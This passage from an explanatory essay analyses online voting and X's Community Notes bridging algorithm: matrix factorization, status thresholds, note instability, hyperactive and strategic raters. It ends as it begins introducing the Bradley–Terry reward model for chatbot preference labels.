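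The second history could have several explanations. Someone might have replied with proof that the council had already tried weekend closures and dropped them. A residents' group might have linked to the thread, or the comment might have risen high enough to reach people outside its friendly early audience. In the first case the late voters are better informed than the early ones, and in the other two they come from a different group.

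*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) uses the order of votes to estimate how good an answer is. The method gives more weight to votes that go against the majority so far than to votes that follow it, and more weight to votes on answers lower down the page. In a test with two invented answers, one got three upvotes and then three downvotes, while the other got alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both had a net score of 0, but the method rated the first slightly lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its downvotes went against a favourable majority.

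That is a reasonable way to correct for herding, but it assumes the answer's quality didn't change. If a software update had made the first answer wrong after its third upvote, the early votes would have been right when people cast them.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 120 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. In about three-quarters of them, its rankings agreed better with helpfulness ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, than either net scores or an older correction did. In the politics community, the average rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Both figures are low, and GPT-4o's ratings are a debatable standard of helpfulness on political questions.

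### What timestamps would recover

A full list of vote times would show the order of the votes and the score at any moment, and so roughly what each voter saw. A researcher who had this list for every item on the page and knew the sorting rule could also reconstruct most of the items' positions. The posting times of comments help a little too. If a later comment outscores an earlier one, a head start can't explain the gap, and Stanford researchers used this reasoning when they turned Reddit threads into training data. The rating times in the Community Notes data let outsiders follow changes in a note's status.

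Vote times do not show how many people saw a comment and did nothing. Ten upvotes in an hour could come from 20 readers, half of whom liked the comment enough to vote, or from 1,000 readers, 1% of whom did. In Hogg and Lerman's terms, votes measure only the product of appeal and visibility, so doubling one and halving the other would produce the same votes. Liu and colleagues have the same gap in their data and leave out answers that people read without voting.

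To fill it, a site would have to log each time it showed an item to someone, with the item's position, its displayed score and whether the person voted. The log would show how many people saw the item, or at least how many screens it appeared on, but not how carefully anyone read it. In the browser logs that Glenski and colleagues collected, people voted on 73% of posts without first opening the content or the comments.

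Even a complete log wouldn't separate the effect of position from that of herding, since an answer with a high score usually has a high position too. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate them in Stack Exchange data by looking for factors that affected an answer's position or early votes but had no other influence on its final score. They concluded that ordinary regression had understated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of about two. Their estimates depend on those factors having no other influence, which the data can't prove. A site could avoid the problem by showing a small share of readers the answers in random order with the scores hidden, though those readers would get a worse page.

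Researchers can also collect fresh opinions from people who see neither score nor rank. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) did this with an online game that used 400 pairs of images from Reddit. About 50 players judged each pair by choosing the image they preferred. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score only 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its subreddit, the figure rose to nearly 90%. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the players and the original voters, but small gaps in score were weak evidence of what people preferred.

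## How Community Notes scores agreement across viewpoints

Even with a complete log of vote times and screen positions, we could not tell whether the 60 people who liked the weekend trial belong to one bloc. For Community Notes, X has a record of how each rater judged other notes. Its bridging algorithm uses that record to estimate how much of a note's support came from people who were likely to approve of it anyway.

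### Predicting each rating

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues designed the algorithm while working at Twitter and describe it in *Birdwatch* (2022). The algorithm starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell contains 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not (later versions use 0.5 for "somewhat helpful"). Most cells are empty. In the programme's first 45 weeks, the median note had only four ratings.

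The algorithm predicts the number in each filled cell by adding four terms:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a global term, which reflects how readily raters in general choose "helpful".
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. It is positive for someone who calls most notes helpful and negative for a harsh rater.
- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have accounted for what they can.
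- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the rater's viewpoint factor times the note's. If both have the same sign, the prediction goes up, and if the signs differ, it goes down.

Suppose the global term and a rater's leniency add up to 0.4, and a note has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.6. A rater with a factor of 0.5 has a predicted rating of 0.4 + 0.1 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. An equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5 has a predicted rating of 0.4 + 0.1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.2.

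Recommender systems commonly use this technique, matrix factorization, to predict what each person will like. Community Notes instead uses one term, the note intercept, as the note's score for everybody.

The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It places two raters at opposite ends of the line if they tend to give opposite ratings to the same notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the signs are arbitrary, because reversing all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. A positive factor therefore doesn't stand for a particular camp. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) warns that the line may not be about party politics, since it reflects whatever divides the raters most consistently.

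### Why the intercept has the larger penalty

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ*i*ᵤ² + Σ*i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σ*f*ᵤ² + Σ*f*ₙ²)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The rest penalizes large values, which keeps a handful of ratings from producing extreme scores. The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, so when either could account for a note's ratings, the solution with the smallest penalty relies mainly on the factor.

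Take a note with 20 "helpful" ratings, all from people with a factor of 0.5, and let the global term and leniency again add up to 0.4. The intercept and the viewpoint term have to account for the remaining 0.6. If we hold the raters' numbers fixed, the total is smallest when the intercept supplies about

1 / (1 + 5*f*ᵤ²)

of that amount, which is 44% here. The note gets an intercept of 0.27, well below the 0.40 it needs to appear on X. If the two penalties were equal, the 5 in the formula would be a 1. The intercept would supply 80% and reach 0.48, and a single bloc could put its note on display.

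Now suppose that half of the 20 ratings come from people with a factor of −0.5. A positive note factor would improve the predictions for one side but worsen them for the other, so the intercept has to account for nearly all of the 0.6. The table shows the same arithmetic for five notes, with side A at 0.5 and side B at −0.5.

| Note | "Helpful" from side A | "Helpful" from side B | Net score | Approval rate | Note intercept | Note factor | Status under the 2022 thresholds |
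|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides like it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | Helpful |
| Only side A rates it | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 20 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.66 | Needs More Ratings |
| The sides disagree | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.99 | Needs More Ratings |
| Each side is split | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0 | Needs More Ratings |
| Both sides dislike it | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −20 | 0% | −0.40 | 0 | Not Helpful |

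Neither the net score nor the approval rate can separate the top two notes, and the pilot's 84% rule would have displayed both.

The protection against blocs weakens when raters are near the middle of the line. Twenty people with a factor of 0.3 would give their note an intercept of 0.41, just enough to display it. Goyal and colleagues describe a related problem with newcomers. The penalty pulls a new rater's factor towards zero until they have rated more notes, so a committed partisan with few ratings looks neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on the intercept. Wojcik and colleagues limited this problem by excluding raters with fewer than ten ratings.

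### From a score to a status

In 2022, a note with at least five ratings was labelled Helpful if its intercept was 0.40 or higher and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between were labelled Needs More Ratings. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing a good note to displaying a bad one, which is also why they penalised intercepts so heavily.

The threshold for Helpful has not moved in more recent descriptions. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give 0.40 for Helpful and −0.05 for Not Helpful, and note that the live system makes further adjustments. A revision of the ranking guide by Community Notes (2025) documents some of them. Since February 2025, a note has also become Not Helpful if it meets three conditions:

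1. At least three raters on each side of zero have rated it.
2. The average rating is 0.4 or less on each side.
3. The mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.

A note that averages 0.35 on one side and 0.2 on the other meets the last two conditions. This rule gives each side equal weight even if one has 50 raters and the other has three, so it bridges viewpoints more directly than the intercept does. The guide also describes a higher threshold for notes that get surprisingly many "incorrect" ratings from people who would rarely give one.

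X runs the same model on several slices of the data. The Core model covers countries where the programme is well established, and other models cover newer countries and particular topics. The scoring may change again. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

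### What readers thought of the notes

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with the 84% rule by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Everyone saw a tweet that contributors had written a note about. One group saw only the tweet, and another saw it with the note. Both groups said whether they agreed with a summary of the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and judged how helpful the note was.

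The second wave of the survey, in December 2021, included 7,387 people and used 38 notes. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Those who saw a note that met the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. People also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful. The table shows the share of each group who found the notes at least somewhat helpful, with margins of error.

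| Party | 84% rule, December 2021 | Bridging, December 2021 | Bridging, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% (± 3) | 75% (± 6) | 78% |
| Independents | 41% (± 5) | 51% (± 9) | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% (± 6) | 47% (± 12) | 48% |

The gains over the 84% rule were largest among Republicans and independents, the groups that had liked that rule's notes least. We would hope to see this from bridging, but the margins of error overlap for all three groups, and only 16% of respondents were Republicans.

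The gap between 41% and 22% is hard to interpret, partly because bridging was more selective than the 84% rule. In the paper's main comparison, 89% of the respondents had tweets whose notes met the 84% rule, and 24% had tweets whose notes bridging selected. The 84% rule therefore passed nearly everything in the survey, and its 22% is the same as the average for all the notes. Some of bridging's advantage may come from being stricter, and a 95% rule might also have done better than the 84% rule.

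The two rules also chose notes on different tweets. In an unweighted model in the paper's appendix, about 32% of people who saw no note agreed with the tweets in the bridging group, compared with 23% for tweets chosen by the 84% rule. Among people who saw a note, the figures were 21% and 20%. Readers were about equally sceptical after seeing either set of notes, but the bridging notes were attached to more believable tweets. Correcting a believable claim is arguably more useful, but the larger drop in agreement doesn't show that the bridging notes themselves were better.

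Wojcik and colleagues had also used the December results to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. They tested it on new notes in April 2022, with 15,935 people. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Some of these notes had scores from 0.3 to 0.4, too low for display, which may have lowered the figure. The April survey confirms that the bridging notes worked, but it can't show whether they worked better than notes chosen by the 84% rule, because it included none of those.

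To see whether notes improved after Birdwatch adopted bridging on February 28, 2022, Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge 160 notes, half from the months before the change and half from the months after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.155). Bridging also gave a status to a smaller share of notes than the old rule did. There is fairly good evidence that bridging chooses notes with wider appeal, but only weak evidence that those notes inform people better than notes chosen by a strict majority rule would.

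### What the status leaves out

The viewpoint factor captures whether disagreement about a note falls along the divide between the two sides, which a net score does not. In the table of five notes, the note that divides the two sides and the note that splits each side evenly have the same intercept, approval rate and net score, and differ only in their viewpoint factor.

Readers on X never see it. Both notes remain in Needs More Ratings, the same status as a note that hardly anyone has rated.

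The data are public, so researchers can run the algorithm themselves. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Request a Note* and analysed helpfulness and polarization separately. They studied posts on which at least five users had requested a note. Contributors wrote notes for just over half of these posts, and were less likely to write one if the post was political. Political disputes are probably under-represented among the notes even before anyone rates them.

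A note can also have a large factor without any recorded disagreement. The note that only side A rated has a factor of 0.66, even though nobody on side B had objected to it. The model infers opposition from one-sided support, which is often a reasonable guess, but anyone using the factor to measure disagreement should check that both sides have rated the note.

The score also combines different reasons for the same rating. Community Notes acknowledges in a separate revision of its guide that ratings often reflect the post as well as the note. Someone may reject an accurate note because the post was obviously a joke. Contributors can attach tags such as "Note Not Needed", so the data retain some of these reasons, but the core formula doesn't use them.

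### Filtering out raters who disagree with the outcome

The 2022 algorithm fitted the model twice. It used the first fit to give each note a provisional status, dropped raters whose "valid" ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, and then fitted the model again without them.

A rating was valid if it was among the first five on a note and came within 48 hours of the note's creation. Because X published ratings with a 48-hour delay, the time limit made it harder to earn a good record by copying others. Contributors who had written notes had to meet further requirements, including having at least five provisionally Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Together, the filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

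The filter did not count ratings of notes that were provisionally in Needs More Ratings, so two blocs could disagree over a contested note without harming anyone's record. Raters were at risk when they disagreed with a judgment that both sides broadly shared. Many of these raters were probably careless or malicious. But a doctor who noticed an error that nearly everyone else had missed would also have failed to match, and if this happened often enough, the second fit would have excluded all her ratings, including the ones nobody disputed.

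X does not apply this filter in its topic models because, according to the 2025 guide, it removes too many ratings for them to work well. This suggests that the filter discards a substantial amount of useful data, even where nobody objects to it in principle.

### Anticipating the outcome

In September 2022, Community Notes gave contributors a direct reason to predict each note's eventual status when rating it. A contributor's Rating Impact score rises when their rating agrees with that status and falls when it doesn't, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes.

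Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this encourages people to rate what they expect others to think. In their model, a contributor reports

*k* × own opinion + (1 − *k*) × expected outcome

where *k* is lower for more controversial notes. If a contributor privately rates a note at 0.9, expects an outcome of 0.3 and has a *k* of 0.5, she reports 0.6. The formula is close to the herding model of Kontalexi and colleagues, except that the pull comes from a forecast instead of a displayed average. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if people behave like this, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness remain wrong for at least some notes however many ratings it collects. It also mistakes moderate members of the minority for members of the majority.

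They then looked for signs of this in the public data by comparing the periods before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from about 42% to 36%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 contributors who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

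These changes fit the theory, but X also relaxed its definition of Helpful around the same time. Wojcik and colleagues mention that Twitter began showing notes to all US users in early October 2022, which would have changed the posts contributors wrote about and the audience they wrote for. Following the same 1,202 people guards against an influx of new raters, but not against a change in what those people were rating. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of topics descriptive.

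Bertani and colleagues found that raters' factors had already started to bunch less tightly into two camps in March 2022, six months before Rating Impact. Over the same period, negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but followed the old partisan lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues think bridging itself may have encouraged people to judge notes across the divide. The factors could be less divided because contributors agree more, hide their disagreement, or are rating different notes, and we can't tell which from the factors alone.

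### Other ways to weight raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving contributors more weight if they are predictable, whether or not they agree with the outcome. The method fits the usual model, calculates the average squared gap between each rater's actual and predicted ratings, and fits the model again with weights of

1 / (average squared gap)

People who consistently disagree with the majority keep their influence because their ratings are easy to predict from their viewpoint factors. In tests on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

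Goyal and colleagues examined the same kind of weighting and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The most predictable rater is often a pure partisan, who approves of everything from one side and nothing from the other. If the model's typical error is 0.1 for the partisan and 0.3 for a thoughtful rater whose views don't fit the line, the weights are 100 and about 11, so the partisan counts about nine times as much. Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights on real ratings from 2024 and found that the weights rose sharply towards the extremes of the viewpoint line.

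The alternative they propose, called Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, gives each rater a number *q*ᵤ that multiplies the note intercept:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *q*ᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The usual model sets *q*ᵤ to 1 for everyone. The new model assigns a high *q*ᵤ to raters whose ratings closely follow the note intercepts after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, and a low *q*ᵤ to people who rate at random or purely by side. A rater's influence on a note's score depends on *q*ᵤ.

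Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most people's influence barely changed, but the bottom 1% of raters had less than half the usual weight. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. When simulated groups of partisans marked down good notes from the other side, the scores of those notes moved 8% to 39% less than under the standard model.

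"Accuracy" here means closeness to each model's own later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well. Goyal and colleagues point this out and add a test on artificial data, where they knew the true quality of every note. Their model also came closer to the true quality in that test, but they had generated the data from the same kind of formula the model uses.

Weighting by predictability protects a consistent dissenter, but it also protects a consistent partisan. Weighting by *q*ᵤ reduces the partisan's influence, so it looks better for resisting organised campaigns. But it still favours raters who agree with scores computed from everyone's ratings, so the doctor who keeps finding errors that others miss would lose influence again. Neither method can identify a lone rater who is right, because the ratings contain no outside evidence about who is right.

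### Agreement and accuracy

That limit applies to bridging as a whole. A high intercept means that people who usually disagree found a note helpful, but they can share a mistake. When Wojcik and colleagues prepared the April survey, they started with 103 notes that had scored at least 0.3 and removed three for factual errors on matters of broad public interest. Leaving them out was the ethical choice, but it means the survey could not measure what happens when the algorithm selects a false note.

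The opposite error, hiding a true note, is probably more common. The algorithm can select a note only if some people on each side accept it, and Wojcik and colleagues recognised that in an extreme case the algorithm might work well only on trivial topics. They reported that in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. Still, Chuai and colleagues reported that only around 10% of all notes reach readers. Raters can also withhold agreement deliberately. A note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy lost its Helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its 160,000 subscribers to rate it down, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors*.

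Agreement across viewpoints is still evidence that a note is accurate. Two groups with different biases are less likely to make the same mistake than two groups with the same bias, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a majority of the same size within one group. This advantage is smaller when the mistake is unrelated to what divides the groups. For example, people on the left and right may be equally likely to misread a medical statistic.

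### Disputes that do not fit on one line

The model represents disagreement along only one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more dimensions as the programme grew. Goyal and colleagues defend keeping one, for two reasons. A typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra dimensions may capture noise. A single dimension also explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

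Congress is a weak guide to other places, though. It has two parties with strong discipline, and its members don't choose what to vote on the way raters choose notes. A small improvement in average prediction can also hide a large failure on a few topics. Imagine a country where most political arguments divide left from right, but arguments about language divide a large region from a small one, with left and right equally common in both. Because most notes concern left and right, that becomes the model's line. A note about language policy then gets 17 "helpful" ratings from the large region and three "not helpful" ratings from the small one. With the same baseline of 0.4 as before, its factor is close to zero and its intercept is

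(17 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4) / 20.15 ≈ 0.45

The note would appear as Helpful with no approval from raters in the small region. When the line doesn't capture a dispute, bridging behaves much like the majority rule it replaced, which would also have passed this note at 85%.

Separate models for regions and topics reduce the problem because each fits its own line. A model trained only on notes about language could find the regional split if it had enough ratings. But it would still have only one line, so it would do poorly on a topic that divides people by both region and party.

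## How Community Notes ratings change over time

X recalculates the status of recent notes as new ratings arrive, so a note that appears under a post at noon may be gone by evening. Someone who returns to the post sees only that the note has disappeared, but the public data include timestamped ratings and a status history for every note. This history records when a note first left Needs More Ratings, when it moved to its current status and when X locked that status (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). Since January 2023, X has locked statuses two weeks after a note's creation.

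With these records, a researcher can separate the ratings a note received before it appeared from those it received after, look up how the same raters judged other notes, and rerun the scoring code with some ratings left out. None of this is possible with a net score. If a comment rises from +20 to +40, the score doesn't show whether the extra votes came from people who agree with the first voters or from people who usually oppose them.

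The data don't show how many people read a note without rating it, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that X removes deleted notes from the data it releases.

### Notes that disappear after display

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, used these records to follow 437,396 notes, with 35 million ratings, from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes (10.0%) at some point and later removed 13,202 of those (30.2%). The notes that stayed on display made up 7.0% of the total.

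The odds of removal were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, and about 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by verified users and by people with many followers were also more likely to be removed.

To find out what happened when a note appeared, Chuai and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that compares the level and trend of a measure before and after an event. They divided the four hours on each side of a note's first display into 15-minute intervals and fitted this equation:

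*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*D* + β₃(*D* × *T*) + a constant for each note

*Y* is the measure of interest, *T* counts the intervals from display, and *D* is 0 before display and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the trend before display, β₂ is the jump at display, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. Each note has its own constant, so that a permanent difference between popular and obscure notes doesn't look like an effect of display.

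The number of ratings per interval jumped by 39.3% overall, by 89.5% for notes that X later removed, and by 17.3% for stable notes. For this measure, the researchers used a version of the equation suited to counts.

They also measured the net score, upvotes minus downvotes, in each 15-minute interval. It jumped by 0.503 for the notes that later disappeared and by only 0.154 for those that stayed. If those jumps had lasted for the full four hours, they would have added about eight net upvotes to a note that disappeared and two or three to one that stayed. Someone watching only the net scores would probably have expected the wrong notes to stay.

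An interrupted time series is most convincing when the timing of the event is unrelated to the outcome. Here the timing depends on the ratings, because X displays a note once its ratings are good enough. The post may also be spreading quickly at that moment, which would bring in more raters whether or not the note was visible. The jump is good evidence that rating behaviour changed around display, but factors other than display may have affected its size.

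### How net approval can rise while agreement falls

Chuai and colleagues then divided raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's writer. They estimated this similarity with a version of the scoring model that has 200 dimensions of viewpoint instead of the one in X's model, so it could pick up disputes that don't fit on a single line. In the eight-hour window, raters similar to the writer gave 26.5% of the ratings, opposed raters gave 7.9%, and people in between gave the rest. The table shows the jump in upvotes minus downvotes per interval for each group.

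| Raters | Notes later removed | Stable notes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the writer | +0.298 | +0.087 |
| In between | +0.287 | +0.070 |
| Opposed to the writer | −0.083 | −0.011 |
| Everyone | +0.503 | +0.154 |

For the removed notes, the first three figures add up almost exactly to the fourth. The small drop among opposed raters doesn't show in the total because the other two groups gained much more.

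The bridging algorithm treats that drop differently. Take the note from the previous section that ten people on each side had found helpful, and suppose that 40 more people rate it once it is on display. Thirty are from side A and like it, and ten are from side B and don't. With the same simplified arithmetic as before, its numbers change like this:

| | "Helpful" from side A | "Helpful" from side B | Net score | Approval rate | Note intercept | Status |
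|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first display | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 | 100% | 0.60 | Helpful |
| After 40 more ratings | 40 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 40 | 83% | 0.35 | Needs More Ratings |

The net score doubles, but the note is removed. Side A's extra support mostly increases the note's viewpoint factor, while side B's approval rate falls from 100% to 50%, bringing the intercept below the required 0.40. The actual change among opposed raters was much smaller, a little over one net vote per removed note over four hours, but that could be enough to remove a note that had only just passed the threshold.

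### Did opponents suppress good notes or find real faults?

Opposed raters may have marked notes down for political reasons. Or new readers may have seen the notes once they were displayed and noticed errors that the early raters had missed, in which case removing the notes was right.

Chuai and colleagues tested the influence of these ratings by rerunning X's scoring code, which had reproduced 99.8% of the actual note statuses. When they left out the ratings that similar and opposed raters gave after a note was displayed, the scores of removed notes rose substantially and those of stable notes fell slightly. When they left out only those from opposed raters, scores rose for both kinds of note, but more for removed notes.

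The test is good evidence that opposed raters helped lower these notes' scores, but it can't show why they rated the notes as they did. If an opposed rater had rated a note down because of a false date, deleting her rating would have raised the score just as much as deleting a partisan's.

The researchers favour the political explanation and offer other evidence for it. After notes were displayed, opposed raters became more negative about those that cited high-quality sources and those with left-leaning or neutral sources, but showed no clear change towards those with right-leaning sources. Raters similar to the writer became more favourable by about the same amount whether a note's sources were good or poor. Most of the remaining raters also became more favourable, which would be surprising if the notes had obvious faults.

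A note can still have less obvious faults, such as misquoting a reputable source. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used AI models to check health notes for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. Only 73% of the notes that X's raters had found Helpful passed all three checks. They think raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. The AI models surely made mistakes too, but with 27% of the notes failing, late raters could easily have found real errors.

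The rules for scoring raters may also matter. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, a rating given after a note's first verdict generally doesn't affect the rater's helpfulness score, but it counts as much as any other rating towards the note's status. This makes it less risky to rate a displayed note unfairly, but it also gives honest critics less reason to go along with the expected outcome, so the rule fits either explanation.

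Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination. A more direct test would be to have experts check a random sample of removed and stable notes without knowing which were which.

X has taken steps to reduce how often notes appear only briefly. According to a March 2025 revision of the Community Notes ranking guide, published after the period Chuai and colleagues studied, every note waits at least 30 minutes after qualifying before appearing. If a statistical model predicts that the note will lose Helpful status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. The model uses how suddenly the ratings arrived and how people rated other notes on the same post. The removal rate may therefore be lower now than 30.2%, but some good notes also have to wait. X sets the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually settle as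 Helpful.

### Delays and notes that never get a verdict

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) has the newest full count, based on the data X released on October 1, 2026. About 267,540 of 3,133,544 notes (8.5%) had Helpful status. This slightly understates the success rate, because the writers of 19.6% of the notes argue that a post is accurate, and X's rules don't allow such notes to appear. About 10.6% of the remaining notes were Helpful.

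Wack and Warren don't report how many notes remain in Needs More Ratings, so the latest figures for that are from mid-2025. The samples in the table overlap and differ in what they cover.

| Study | Notes | Still in Needs More Ratings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 30,791 English health notes, to August 2025 | 87.9% | Median of 10.4 hours from post to first note, then 7.2 hours to a first verdict |
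| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | About 1.8 million, to July 2025 | 88.5% | Median of 6.2 hours from note to Helpful; 15.3 hours from post to Helpful |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 1.6 million, January 2021 to January 2025 | 87.7% | Average of 26 hours before a note appears |

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also report that notes took an average of 21.7 hours to reach Helpful status. This is more than three times their median, partly because a minority of notes take days. Their figures cover only notes from January 2023 to May 2025 that kept their status until X locked it, so they exclude notes that appeared and then disappeared.

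More recent delays look similar. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which the median time to reach Helpful status was 5.9 hours for notes by people and 7.4 hours for notes by AI. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. By October, 968 of them (3.3%) had a note on display. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 appeared before that question. Grok usually replied within about a minute, but its answer can't replace agreement among raters.

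A shortage of ratings explains part of the delay. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore rose by only about 3%. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can write notes on posts that few people see, and that nobody has to rate those notes.

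In the field test, AI notes reached Helpful less often than notes by people, but they also received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). Among notes with at least 30 ratings, AI notes and notes by people reached Helpful at about the same rate (27.9% and 27.0%), which suggests that the overall gap was partly due to the number of ratings.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) argues that the 0.40 threshold therefore tests the number of ratings as well as a note's quality, since the penalty in the formula holds the intercept down. The paper proposes comparing the ratings of new notes with those of notes that X has already displayed. Using this method alongside the current rule would add 35,945 notes, and notes that both rules select would appear a median of 0.9 hours sooner. But if X kept checking the added notes until their statuses locked, 22,351 would remain displayed and about 38% would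 appear and then disappear. That share is higher than Chuai and colleagues found under X's rule, although the two samples cover different notes.

### A small group of very active raters

When ratings are scarce, the most active raters have more opportunities to affect the outcome. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings.

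These people also seem to be more partisan. For posts by authors with a known party leaning, Nudo and colleagues counted how often each rater supported notes against Democrats and against Republicans. The most active tenth divided more sharply into two camps than less active raters, and leaned Republican overall. They also returned to the same authors more often than expected by chance.

This measure of partisanship depends on which notes people choose to rate. Someone who rated only accurate notes on misleading posts by Democrats would look strongly Republican, even if every rating was fair. The measure is therefore better evidence of one-sided attention than of dishonest rating.

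To measure how the most active raters affect notes, Nudo and colleagues reran the public scoring code without them. When they left out ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes, or about 3%, lost that status, and another 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. In the largest test, the researchers left out 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters (the paper misprints this as roughly 0.007%). Of the notes rated Not Helpful before or after this removal, only 69% were rated Not Helpful both times.

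Three percent is a lot for ten people, but it doesn't mean that they pushed those notes through unfairly. Removing them also removes a large number of ratings, and some notes would have lost reasonable support. Nudo and colleagues didn't compare the result with removing the same number of ratings at random, which would show whether the effect came from these particular people or just from the number of ratings they made. They also unlocked old notes so the code could rescore them, and they assumed that nobody else would have stepped in to rate the affected notes.

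Their suggestions include capping each person's activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight. Either would limit the influence of a few people, but most notes are already waiting for a verdict, and a strict cap could leave even more without enough ratings.

### Strategic rating

Raters can also manipulate the algorithm by coordinating to create a false appearance of agreement between people with different viewpoints. *Gaming Consensus*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used past data from the live system to show that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes above the threshold for display.

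They also proved that a "Not Helpful" rating can, in unusual cases, raise a note's helpfulness score. This cannot happen with a net score, where a downvote always subtracts one point. In Community Notes, a rating also changes the model's estimates of viewpoint, so it doesn't always move the score in the direction the rater chose.

The 10.7% figure applies to the core scoring model without X's extra protections against abuse and coordinated groups, so it probably overstates the risk in the live system. The researchers have since deployed mitigations in X's algorithm.

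## What a pairwise label records

Community Notes can look for agreement across viewpoints because X knows how each rater judged many other notes. Developers who train chatbots on pairwise labels often have no such record. They have many comparisons, each recording which of two responses someone chose, and the usual training formula treats those choices as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them all.

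### From choices to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives response A the score *r*(A) and response B the score *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Solving for the difference that corresponds to a probability *p* gives

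*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An even split corresponds to a difference of 0, a 60% preference for A to 0.41, and a 90% preference to 2.20.

During training, the reward model incurs a penalty, called a loss, for each label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give the standard version:

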